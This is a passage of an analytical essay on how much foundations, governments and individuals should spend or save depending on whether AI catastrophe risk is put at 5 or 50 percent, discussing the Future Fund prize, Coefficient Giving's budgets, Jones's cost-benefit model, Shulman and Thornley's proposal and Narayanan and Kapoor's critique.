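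Nick Beckstead, who then worked at the fund, acknowledged that entrants might not trust people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI safety to admit that the spending was a mistake. The fund therefore asked the forecasting company Good Judgment Inc. to choose a separate panel of superforecasters. If the fund refused an entry one of the large prizes but the panel thought it deserved one, the entrant could still receive $200,000 or more. The fund conceded that superforecasters had proved themselves only on shorter-term questions, and compared them to a lay jury. The panel could have decided who got some of the money, but the fund wouldn't have had to change its own estimates.

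FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, about six weeks before the deadline. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the fund was now very unlikely to pay the prizes. Nobody found out whether an entry would have moved an estimate past a threshold, or what the fund would then have done with its money.

### Where 5 and 50 percent fall

The fund's 15 percent estimate is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070. On the same condition, an estimate of 5 percent is below the fund's lower threshold and an estimate of 50 percent is above its upper one. Persuading the fund to adopt either figure would have earned $500,000, but neither is extreme enough for the larger prize.

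The comparison changes if 5 and 50 percent are estimates of overall risk, which account for the chance that AGI never arrives. The fund gave no probability for AGI by 2070, but its other answers imply a figure between 20 and 60 percent. At 40 percent, the fund's overall risk from AGI built by 2070 would be 15 × 0.4 = 6 percent, and its two thresholds would be about 3 and 14 percent. A person who estimates 5 percent would then be close to the fund's position, while a person who estimates 50 percent would still be far above the upper threshold. The difference between overall risk and risk conditional on AGI has since narrowed, because many people now expect AGI within about ten years.

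The estimates were also Beckstead's own, and he said in a footnote that they didn't necessarily represent the views of the rest of the team or its funders. He said he would regard them as fair betting odds. He also found an earlier analysis by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broadly reasonable, though he thought its final figure was perhaps a little low.

It is unclear how much disagreement alone would have moved Beckstead. He said that even a small group of technical experts could be quite persuasive if they reached very different conclusions and explained them. A commenter called nostalgebraist replied that Open Philanthropy had already commissioned outside reviews of reports that Beckstead cited, and that several reviewers had disagreed strongly. One of them, the economist Dietrich Vollrath, put the chance of explosive economic growth at about zero. Tom Davidson, who wrote the reports, answered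 that he had responded to each review and that the reviewers were more positive than the quotations suggested. A good response can justify leaving a personal credence unchanged, but a deferential person would still move somewhat because Vollrath had read the argument and remained unconvinced.

### How the best split follows the risk

The fund gave several reasons for paying only for large changes. Large changes would have clearer consequences for its work and be easier to recognise, and the fund thought people attempted them less often even though they could be worth more. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected that this made the rewards arbitrary. For example, if two entries together moved the fund past a threshold, perhaps only the later one would win. Someone with evidence on both sides would also have a reason to publish only the evidence for one side. He suggested paying for every change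 in proportion to its size.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher, replied that a change one tenth as large is worth only about one hundredth as much. His argument depends on how a funder should divide a budget when returns diminish.

Suppose each doubling of the money spent on a cause brings the same further benefit. The benefit of spending *s* on the cause is then proportional to *w* ln *s*. The weight *w* is the risk multiplied by its tractability, meaning the share of that risk that each doubling removes. (If some catastrophes are worse than others, the weight also includes the size of the loss.) The next dollar spent on the cause does an amount of good proportional to *w*/*s*. If this differs between two causes, the funder can do more good by moving a dollar from one to the other, so the best split makes *w*/*s* equal for all of them. Each cause's share of the budget is therefore its share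 of the total weight:

share of cause *i* = *w*ᵢ / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …).

Suppose AI's weight is 5 at a credence of 5 percent and 50 at 50 percent. If the other causes have a combined weight of 10, AI gets a third of the money (5/15) at the lower credence and five sixths (50/60) at the higher one. If their combined weight is only 1, AI gets most of the money at either credence.

The rule also gives the cost of a wrong split. If the right shares are *a*ᵢ and the funder uses *q*ᵢ, it does as much good as a funder that threw away a fraction

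1 − exp(−Σ *a*ᵢ ln(*a*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ))

of its budget and divided the rest correctly. The table calls this fraction the waste.

| Combined weight of rivals | AI's share at 5 percent | AI's share at 50 percent | Waste if 50 is right and the funder uses 5 | Waste if 5 is right and the funder uses 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 percent | 98 percent | 11 percent | 20 percent |
| 10 | 33 percent | 83 percent | 41 percent | 46 percent |
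| 100 | 5 percent | 33 percent | 34 percent | 22 percent |

AI's share of the budget changes most, by 52 percentage points, when the rival causes' combined weight is about 16. A funder in that position has good reason to work out how much to defer. That reason is much weaker if the funder sees nothing else as nearly as important as AI, because the rival causes then get little money at either credence.

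In Cotton-Barratt's example, a funder divides its money between projects that help if AGI comes soon and projects that help if it comes late. It thinks the two equally likely, so it splits the budget in half. If it raises its probability for one of them to 51 percent, it shifts 1 percent of the budget, and each dollar shifted does only slightly more good. Raising the probability to 60 percent shifts ten times as much money, with about ten times the average improvement per dollar. By the formula above, the smaller change is worth 0.02 percent of the budget and the larger one 2 percent.

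Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, pointed out that the example assumes logarithmic returns, though he thought the general pattern held more widely. He added that an outsider who is confident the right figure is 60 percent should value small changes differently, because the funder's first step from 50 to 51 percent corrects more of the mistake than any later step, and the last step from 59 to 60 achieves almost nothing. Someone may therefore do a lot of good by persuading a funder only part of the way to their own view.

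### What the thresholds leave out

Suppose Beckstead had followed the logarithmic rule, giving AI a weight equal to his percentage and everything else a combined weight of 10. AI would have received 60 percent of the budget at his estimate of 15 percent, 41 percent at the lower threshold and 78 percent at the upper one. These are large changes, but AI would have remained a major part of the fund's work even at the lower threshold. One commenter similarly doubted that, in practice, a fall to 7 percent would lead the fund to stop investing in AI safety or turn down the best projects.

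Readers can't tell from the published thresholds how much money would have moved, or where. Michael Dickens, who writes about effective giving, noticed that the fund had also left out tractability. He thought it would be very hard to lower the fund's risk estimate from 15 to 1.5 percent, but much easier to get a tenfold change in its estimate of what solving the problem would cost. Either change would have the same effect on the value of each dollar. Beckstead replied that the fund had started with questions it could explain and judge fairly cleanly.

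Tractability can also cancel out a difference in credence. If a person at 50 percent thinks each doubling of spending removes only a tenth as large a share of the risk as a person at 5 percent thinks it does, the weight falls from 50 to 5, and the two should spend the same amount on AI. If the share is a fifth as large, the weight is 10, and AI gets half the budget when the other causes have a combined weight of 10.

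The reasons behind an estimate matter too. David Johnston, another commenter, contrasted two people who both arrive at 50 percent. One has no idea what will happen and divides the probability evenly. The other thinks there is a 50 percent chance that any sufficiently capable AI will cause a catastrophe unless its developers have aligned it extremely well. The second view supports locking down AI development, while the first gives a funder little idea of what to fund. A prize for changing the overall probability would have treated both views the same way.

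The best split also depends on other donors, because, as Cotton-Barratt noted, a funder should try to move everyone's combined spending toward the right shares. Suppose others already spend $60 million on AI and $140 million on rivals of weight 10, and a foundation has another $100 million. At 5 percent, AI should get a third of the combined $300 million, so the foundation gives it $40 million. At 50 percent, AI should get $250 million. The foundation can only bring the total for AI to $160 million, so it gives AI its whole budget.

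A donor with only $1 million should give all of it to the better cause. That cause is AI if its weight divided by 60 exceeds 10/140, which happens at any credence above 4.3 percent. The small donor should therefore give everything to AI at both 5 and 50 percent, while the foundation would more than double its AI grants if its credence rose from 5 to 50 percent.

### A funder whose own staff disagreed

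On November 21, 2022, ten days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Schukraft (2022) promised a replacement for the Future Fund's prize in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) opened the contest the following March, with six prizes totalling $225,000. Its questions about the date of AGI and the risk of catastrophe were almost the same as the Future Fund's, and people could enter work they had begun for the earlier prize.

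Open Philanthropy (2023) published no thresholds. Its judges would reward an essay for changing their central estimate, changing the spread of their probabilities, or showing what further research would be useful. The judges came from both the global health team and the long-term future team within Open Philanthropy, and their estimates of the probability of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070 differed tenfold, from about 5 to about 50 percent. In an earlier survey, four of its staff had answered a broader question about AI systems making the future drastically worse than it could have been. Their answers were 6, 35, 50 and 50 percent.

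Suppose half of a funder's staff put the risk from AI at 5 percent and half put it at 50, and the rival causes have a combined weight of 10. The funder could average the estimates to 27.5 percent and give AI 73 percent of the money. Or it could give each group half of the budget to divide as it thinks best, and AI would get 58 percent. Averaging the estimates wastes 3 percent of the budget if 50 is right and 29 percent if 5 is right. Dividing the budget wastes 13 percent if 50 is right and 12 percent if 5 is right. If the two views are equally likely to be right, averaging does more good in expectation, because misallocating money forgoes more good when the risk is high. Dividing the budget protects better against the more worried half being wrong.

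How a funder combines the estimates matters less here than it did for the $2 billion safety programme. Pooling by odds instead of averaging probabilities lowers AI's share only from 73 to 65 percent.

David Thorstad, a philosopher who has criticised the case for focusing on existential risk, asked for a broader panel of judges because Open Philanthropy's staff had unusual views about AI. He worried that a like-minded group would mostly confirm what it already believed. Another commenter asked why the funder didn't act on the judgement of a diverse outside group if that judgement was more likely to be correct. The organisers had considered outside judges, but they wanted essays that would change their thinking, and an outsider would find it hard to assess whether an essay would do that. This makes sense for a contest meant to improve the staff's reasoning, but it doesn't answer the objection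 that a funder might do better to defer when it decides what to fund.

The contest drew 135 entries, and most of the winners Schukraft announced argued that the risk was lower or AGI further away than the funder believed. One of the first prizes went to an essay arguing that investors in financial markets weren't expecting transformative AI within 30 years. An organiser later warned against assuming that the winners had changed the judges' views much. The judges had been looking for strong challenges, so it was no surprise that the winning essays were sceptical. A member of the team that compares causes said that Open Philanthropy had no single view on the probability of doom or on when AGI would arrive, and that its rough cost-effectiveness estimates depended heavily on the worldview behind them.

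### What the funder did next

According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. In September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year. Its total giving grew more slowly in 2025, by more than half to over $1 billion, so the share going to this AI work rose from roughly a quarter in 2024 to roughly a third in 2025.

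The logarithmic rule gives AI risk a third of the budget when the risk is 5 percent and its rivals have a weight of 10. It gives the same share when the risk is 50 percent and the rivals have a weight of 100, so nobody can work out the funder's credence from its budget.

Coefficient Giving said it made the increase because transformative AI might arrive sooner than it had expected and a wave of new philanthropic money might soon follow. It wanted organisations to start growing before that money arrived, since they need time to hire and plan. It didn't cite a higher estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

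Tractability also mattered. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger explained that more capable AI systems had made safety experiments more practical. His technical safety team increased its grants from $46 million to $157 million in a year. Berger had once doubted that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought, but the predictions of people who expected AGI soon had since proved much more accurate than his own. Their record is a good reason to give more weight to their forecasts of AI progress, though not necessarily to their forecasts of its danger.

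Berger told the journalist Ben Smith in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) that the early case for funding AI safety had rested on "a low probability, but a really big outcome". A funder who reasons this way can give AI a substantial budget without settling whether the risk is 5 or 50 percent, but would need to at least narrow that range to know whether the budget was the right size.

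In his letter, Berger described trying to make the last dollar do the same amount of good "within and sometimes across" causes, which is the condition behind the logarithmic rule. He acknowledged that some budget decisions between worldviews were still zero-sum. For now, his organisation was spreading its AI grants across work that seemed useful in many futures.

Funding has grown so fast that AI safety hasn't had to take money from other causes. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that the available assets of Good Ventures, its largest funder, had risen by about 50 percent in two years. Coefficient Giving (2026) then raised its planned 2026 support for GiveWell's global health programmes from $175 million to $1 billion. With so much money available, staff time became the main limit on its AI and biosecurity work. Dickens (2022) foresaw this possibility. When a funder has enough money for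 the whole project but too few experienced people to choose the grants, a tenfold change in the value of each dollar changes the value of the work by less than tenfold.

Beliefs about AI also affected when Coefficient spent its global health money. If transformative AI goes well, it could make the world so much richer that far fewer people need help, which is a reason to spend sooner. Berger and a colleague who helped make the decision expected transformative AI at different times, but they agreed on spending sooner. A high risk of catastrophe is another reason for a health funder to do so, since any money still unspent if humanity went extinct would not save anyone.

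### What leaders in the field would fund

The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders covered both risk and spending. Its 59 respondents were attending a summit on existential risk and had agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Their median risk estimate was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. Estimates ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 percent.

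Respondents then said whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example by creating a permanent authoritarian state, received an average of +0.78. Improving the future beyond ensuring survival received +0.51. Preventing a takeover by misaligned AI received −0.14, even though many respondents thought AI was very dangerous. A person can consistently think a risk is large and prefer additional work on other problems if that risk already receives more work than they do. Respondents also favoured advocacy and policy over technical safety research. Only 15 percent chose technical safety research when asked to name up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources.

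People who gave AGI at least a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2032 leaned toward more work on misaligned AI, and people who expected it later leaned substantially toward less. The published results contain no similar split by estimated risk, which would show more directly whether people who put the risk at 5 percent want different budgets from people who put it at 50 percent. The split by date is a poor substitute because dates and risk estimates were only weakly correlated (−0.25), so differences in timelines account for only about 6 percent of the variation in risk estimates.

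One critic objected that the organisers had invited people from a fairly narrow group, then recommended memos in which prominent members of that group called for more work on AI-enabled human takeovers. He guessed that the people invited represented about 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser agreed about the selection but thought the memos had less influence, since attendees had voted many of them up and had probably often answered the survey before reading them. The critic also found the spending question ambiguous. Some people may have assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one problem meant less for another, while others may have wanted spending on almost every problem to grow.

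## How much a government should spend to reduce the risk

A government can spend far more than any foundation, but it has to justify the spending to taxpayers, who didn't choose to give the money. Governments usually do this with cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of a policy with what its effects are worth to the people who pay for it. Jones (2025) applies this method to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He had previously studied whether advanced AI is worth building at all. In this paper, he assumes that somebody will build it and asks how much to spend on making it less likely to kill everyone.

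### Putting a price on the risk

US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. American output per person is about $85,000 a year, so even a 1 percent risk of extinction would justify a large effort if it worked.

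Jones compares this with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. He concedes that nobody thinks 4 percent was exactly the right amount. Most of that cost was lost economic activity rather than government spending, so a large figure for AI could include income that people forgo because development slows.

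This comparison and the model count only deaths, so someone who puts AI catastrophe at 5 percent may need a lower figure here if that estimate includes a loss of control that people survive.

### The best share of GDP

In the model, a typical 40-year-old faces a single danger at the end of a ten-year period. Each year the country spends a share *s* of its GDP on reducing the danger and consumes the rest. The remaining risk is

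δ(*s*) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^(*Ts*)].

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, *T* is the number of years, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones sets φ and ξ at one half and *T* at 10. Spending 10 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to one year's GDP and halves the removable part, so a 1 percent risk falls to 0.75 percent. Spending another 10 percent a year over the same decade lowers it only to 0.625 percent.

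Spending should rise until the next dollar of lost consumption hurts people as much as the lower risk helps them. At Jones's baseline values this happens when

e^(6.93*s*) = 423 δ₀ (1 − *s*)².

The left side grows because each dollar removes less risk than the one before. The term (1 − *s*)² shrinks because people value an extra dollar more when they have less money. In the model, someone living on half their usual income values it four times as much. The number 423 is 6.93 × 0.5 × 122, where 6.93 is the rate at which the first spending reduces the removable risk, 0.5 is φ, and 122 is the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption. Jones gets 122 by dividing $10 million by annual consumption of about $56,000, which gives roughly 180, then adjusting for the ten years that will have passed and discounting by 1 percent a year.

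Jones solves the equation for risks of 0.5, 1 and 2 percent. The other rows below extend it to lower and higher risks.

| Ten-year risk without spending | Best share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 percent | 0 | 0.24 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 8.3 percent | 0.39 percent |
| 1 percent | 15.8 percent | 0.67 percent |
| 2 percent | 23.2 percent | 1.2 percent |
| 5 percent | 33 percent | 2.8 percent |
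| 50 percent | 55 percent | 26 percent |

Raising the risk tenfold, from 5 to 50 percent, raises the best share of GDP to spend only about 1.7 times. This is because a country that spends a third of its GDP has already removed nine tenths of the removable risk, and further cuts to consumption are painful. The last row is also far outside the range for which Jones chose his numbers. His main analysis stops at a risk of 2 percent and his most pessimistic one at 10 percent, and nobody has estimated the value of a statistical life from people who faced a 50 percent chance of dying.

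To allow for uncertainty about the inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values. When the risk ranged evenly from 0 to 2 percent, the best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent, but it was zero in 33 percent of runs. When the risk ranged up to 10 percent, the average was 20.7 percent, and the best share was zero in 13 percent of runs. The zeros came from runs in which the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. These averages don't directly show what a government should spend, because it has to choose one budget without knowing which inputs are correct.

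### Counting all ten years of the cost

All these shares look too high, because the equation seems to count only one year's cost of a ten-year programme. In the baseline result, giving up 15.8 percent of $56,000 every year for ten years costs each person about $88,000. The risk falls from 1 to 0.67 percent, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cost is more than twice the benefit, so 15.8 percent cannot be the best share to spend.

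The model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts the ten-year sacrifice as if it lasted one year. Correcting this divides the right side of the equation by ten. The best share of GDP to spend at any risk is then the share the table gives for a tenth of that risk. That is 8.3 percent at a 5 percent risk and 33 percent at a 50 percent risk. The threshold below which a government should spend nothing rises from 0.24 to 2.4 percent. At a 1 percent risk, for example, the first dollar spent buys safety worth only 42 cents.

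The correction undermines Jones's claim that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is usually justified even for people who care only about themselves. It matters less for people who also value future generations. When Jones adds one future generation as large as the present population, the best share of GDP to spend at a 1 percent risk rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. With the full cost counted, it rises from zero to about 5 percent.

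Under the corrected model, a government should still spend an enormous amount at a credence of either 5 or 50 percent, but the two budgets now differ fourfold. If it budgets for a 5 percent risk and the risk is actually 50 percent, each person loses the equivalent of about ten years' current consumption. The loss is about two and a half years' worth if it budgets for 50 percent and the risk is 5 percent.

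Optimal spending also depends on when the risk occurs. Jones's risk falls within ten years, while the 5 percent that AI researchers gave in their survey had no deadline. A 5 percent risk spread evenly until 2100 is about 0.7 percent per decade, and a 50 percent risk is about 9 percent. If the government treats each decade separately, optimal spending in the corrected model is zero for the 5 percent risk and 14 percent of GDP for the 50 percent risk. Someone who expects the danger to arrive soon, as many people now do, should assign much more of the total risk to the coming decade.

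### What governments spend now

The main US office for testing advanced AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. That is about one three-millionth of GDP. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal. He acknowledged that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required".

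The US government also funds AI safety work outside the centre. The National Science Foundation, for instance, announced $20 million in grants for safety research in 2023. But the centre's budget and these grants are small compared with the $5 billion that the government pledged in July 2026 for using AI in scientific research (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

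Britain spends more on its equivalent. In October 2026 it promised its AI Security Institute an extra £120 million ($161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The money is part of a package worth about £600 million, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also lists £165 million for defence against biological threats and £130 million for cyber defence.

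Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying he can't name the right amount but it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion, about 31,000 times the centre's budget. The corrected model's 8.3 percent would be $2.6 trillion a year. Nobody could usefully spend that much on safety research, since the field had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. In practice, governments are deciding whether to spend another $100 million or another few billion, so they need to know what the first dollars would achieve.

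### A smaller programme that counts only living people

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley start from a list of projects instead of a share of GDP. They argue that the US government should fund a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, at a cost of less than $400 billion over a decade. Most of the money would go to biological defences, such as monitoring wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion.

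They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Starting from another writer's estimates, which include a 10 percent existential risk from AI over a century, they put the chance of such a catastrophe from all three sources at about 1.85 percent per decade. That gives the average American roughly a 1 percent chance of dying in one, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

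They then assume that the package lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. With a world population of up to 9 billion, an American's chance of dying falls by at least 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest official value, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 percent of that benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. They think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, and with less cautious values for life and discounting, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

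The argument therefore works on a person-affecting view. Shulman and Thornley think this makes it a better guide for a democracy than an argument based on future generations. If extinction is bad mainly because countless future lives would be lost, almost any sacrifice today would be worth making for a tiny reduction in risk. Governments would have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for bunkers, and voters would vote them out. Shulman and Thornley also expect the extra sacrifice to achieve little, because the best measures pass an ordinary cost-benefit test anyway and each one reduces the benefit of adding others. In their example, safer laboratories and an early-warning system would each cut a 1 percent risk from engineered pathogens by half a percentage point on their own. Once the early-warning system exists, safer laboratories cut the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point.

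They would still count future generations to the extent that living people want to pay to benefit them. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 each a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation.

### What the money would buy

The weakest step in this case is the estimate that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That is plausible for the whole package, but it is little help in estimating how much of the reduction would come from the $10 billion for AI.

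Jones has the same difficulty with φ and ξ, which he chose without any record of past spending. Lowering φ from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts his best share from 15.8 to 5.9 percent of GDP. The best share doesn't rise steadily with ξ. It is 7.2 percent when ξ is 0.2 but only 12.5 percent when ξ is 0.8, because a country doesn't need to spend as much when spending works very well. φ and δ₀ affect the best share only through their product, so a low φ can offset a high risk, just as low tractability can in a foundation's budget.

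Other estimates of how much safety work reduces the risk are far more optimistic. At Jones's baseline, the first $10 billion removes about 1/9,000 of the total risk. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, $10 billion would pay for about 1,100 thirty-year careers, enough to double the field. Under the microdoom model's assumptions about careers, doubling the field removes about 1/41 of the total risk, more than 200 times as much.

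The table shows how this gap affects the decision about the $10 billion, using Shulman and Thornley's most cautious values. The first row spreads the superforecasters' 0.38 percent by 2100 evenly over the decades.

| Ten-year risk | Share of the risk the money must remove | Worth it at Jones's rate? | Worth it at the microdoom rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 percent | 1 part in 32 | No | No |
| 5 percent | 1 part in 3,200 | No | Yes |
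| 50 percent | 1 part in 32,000 | Yes | Yes |

At the microdoom rate the threshold credence is about 0.06 percent, so a minister torn between 5 and 50 percent can approve the money without working out how much to defer. At Jones's rate the threshold is about 14 percent, which falls between the two estimates, so the decision depends on how much the minister defers. Shulman and Thornley's less cautious values lower it to about 6 percent, which is still above 5. The first few billion dollars probably do better than Jones's rate, because his formula makes the first dollar only modestly more useful than the average one, while a field this small should have some unusually good projects that nobody has funded. That favours raising current budgets at either credence, but it doesn't support spending a third of GDP.

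### Whether governments should use these probabilities at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments shouldn't use such probabilities in cost-benefit analysis. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to point to similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because the frequency of small impacts indicates the frequency of large ones, but no such theory covers AI. The third is personal judgement, but in the 2022 forecasting tournament the high estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times the low ones from superforecasters.

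A good track record doesn't solve the problem either. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this one is worse. Someone who greatly exaggerates very small risks can therefore have an excellent record. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can tell a risk of 1 percent from one in a million. It has less force between 5 and 50 percent, where the obstacle is that no comparable events exist, since a few dozen of them would usually show which forecaster was right.

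Narayanan and Kapoor also appeal to political legitimacy. They think a government should be able to explain its reasons to the people its policies burden, and shouldn't restrict anyone's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to companies or other private decision makers using the forecasts, so a researcher choosing a career or a foundation dividing its budget can accept their argument and still use the forecasts. Their argument is also much stronger against a ban on releasing AI models than against a research grant.

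They recognize that even a 1 percent risk to billions of lives would imply that governments should raise spending by orders of magnitude and consider stopping AI development, but they think it would be very unwise to do either on so little evidence. They prefer policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI would increase it. The reader added that policies ought to work well whether the risk is high or negligible. This is a fair criticism. A government that spends $10 million a year is also acting on a guess about the risk, even if it never writes the guess down. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian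 reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief. That doesn't address their objection. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and object only that these particular estimates have too little basis.

Another reader pointed out that it is hard to say what "no mitigation" would mean for AI. An asteroid's path doesn't depend on us, so astronomers can say how likely an impact is if nobody intervenes. But AI companies try to make their systems controllable as an ordinary part of building products that people will buy. This is a bigger problem for Jones than for his critics, because all his results depend on δ₀, the risk with no mitigation.

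Shulman and Thornley accept that their AI estimates are the most speculative of the three, but reply that the estimates often only need to exceed some low value. They can justify part of their package without estimating the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, and pandemics as bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures cost. Narayanan and Kapoor could support such spending without changing their minds about extinction forecasts.

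Their more recent work moves further in this direction. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI with electricity and the internet and rejected the idea that it is a potentially superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They want a broad set of defences, with aligning the models as only one part, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

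Britain's new money for detecting pathogens and finding weaknesses in computer networks fits that advice, because both would be useful even if AI never threatened human survival. Research on keeping control of superhuman AI is harder to justify this way. Some of it makes today's products more reliable, but much of its value depends on a danger whose probability Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate.

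## Saving for retirement and other personal plans

Most people have to decide how much to save for old age. That decision depends on the chance of being alive to spend the money. Unlike the earlier decisions, it doesn't depend on the share of the risk removed, because saving doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely.

### From a total risk to a yearly one

Take a 35-year-old who plans to retire at 65 and puts the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next 20 years at either 5 or 50 percent. To find their chance of reaching 65, they first need the yearly *hazard*, the rate at which the danger arrives. If the hazard is constant, a total risk *p* over *T* years implies

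*h* = −ln(1 − *p*)/*T*.

The annual hazard *h* is about 0.26 percent for a 5 percent risk and 3.5 percent for a 50 percent risk. If every catastrophe is fatal and other causes of death are ignored, the chance of surviving 30 years is e^(−30*h*), or about 93 percent in the first case and 35 percent in the second.

They also assume that the danger continues at the same rate after the first 20 years. If it ended then, the chances would be 95 and 50 percent. In the discussion of *no one in my org puts money in their pension*, one commenter explained that recent AI models had brought forward the latest plausible dates more than the median date. The latest plausible dates are the right ones to look at when planning a pension, because someone who expects AI to transform the world in ten years, but is very unsure of the date, may well need money in thirty.

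### How much less to save

In the simplest model, life has two periods of equal length. The person earns everything in the first and lives on savings in the second. Utility is logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of wellbeing, and there is no interest or impatience. If *q* is the chance of being alive in the second period, the person chooses the saved share *x* that maximises

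ln(1 − *x*) + *q* ln *x*, which gives *x* = *q*/(1 + *q*).

Someone certain to survive saves half their income. The share falls to 48 percent at a credence of 5 percent and to 26 percent at a credence of 50 percent. These shares are too high for real life because most people work for longer than they are retired. If retirement is half as long as working life, the shares are 32 and 15 percent. In both cases, raising the credence from 5 to 50 percent cuts saving roughly in half.

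Acting on the wrong credence is about as bad as losing a tenth of one's income, whether the right one is 5 percent or 50 percent. Someone who compromises by giving the two credences equal weight has a 64 percent chance of reaching 65 and should save 39 percent. They lose the equivalent of only 2 percent of their income if the right credence was 5 percent, and 4 percent if it was 50 percent.

### Surviving without savings

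Saving makes sense under both credences. A person who spends everything and survives may face decades of poverty, which is much worse than having lived a little more modestly than necessary before dying in a catastrophe. In the simple model, having nothing in old age is infinitely bad, so even a 1 percent chance of survival justifies saving about 1 percent of income.

Most retired Americans have something to fall back on. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement*, puts the average Social Security payment at $2,095 a month, which is about 40 percent of a $63,000 salary. A state pension makes it less disastrous to reach old age without savings. If it replaces a fraction *b* of the person's earlier income, and each dollar saved grows to *R* dollars, the best share to save is

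(*qR* − *b*)/(*R*(1 + *q*)),

or nothing if the result is negative. A safe investment could roughly double the money. In March 2026 the 30-year real interest rate (the rate after inflation) was 2.75 percent, according to Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). At that rate, $1 grows to $2.26 in 30 years.

| Risk over 20 years | Chance of reaching 65 | Share saved, no pension | Share saved, 40 percent pension, no interest | Share saved, 40 percent pension, money doubles |
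|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 percent | 50 percent | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| 5 percent | 93 percent | 48 percent | 27 percent | 38 percent |
| 50 percent | 35 percent | 26 percent | Nothing | 11 percent |
| 75 percent | 12.5 percent | 11 percent | Nothing | Nothing |

Saving for a pension stops making sense when a person's estimate of AI risk exceeds a threshold. If the money doubles, the threshold is 66 percent, so someone undecided between estimates of 5 and 50 percent should save something in either case. If savings earn nothing, the threshold falls to 46 percent, and the same person has to decide how much to defer to others before deciding whether to save.

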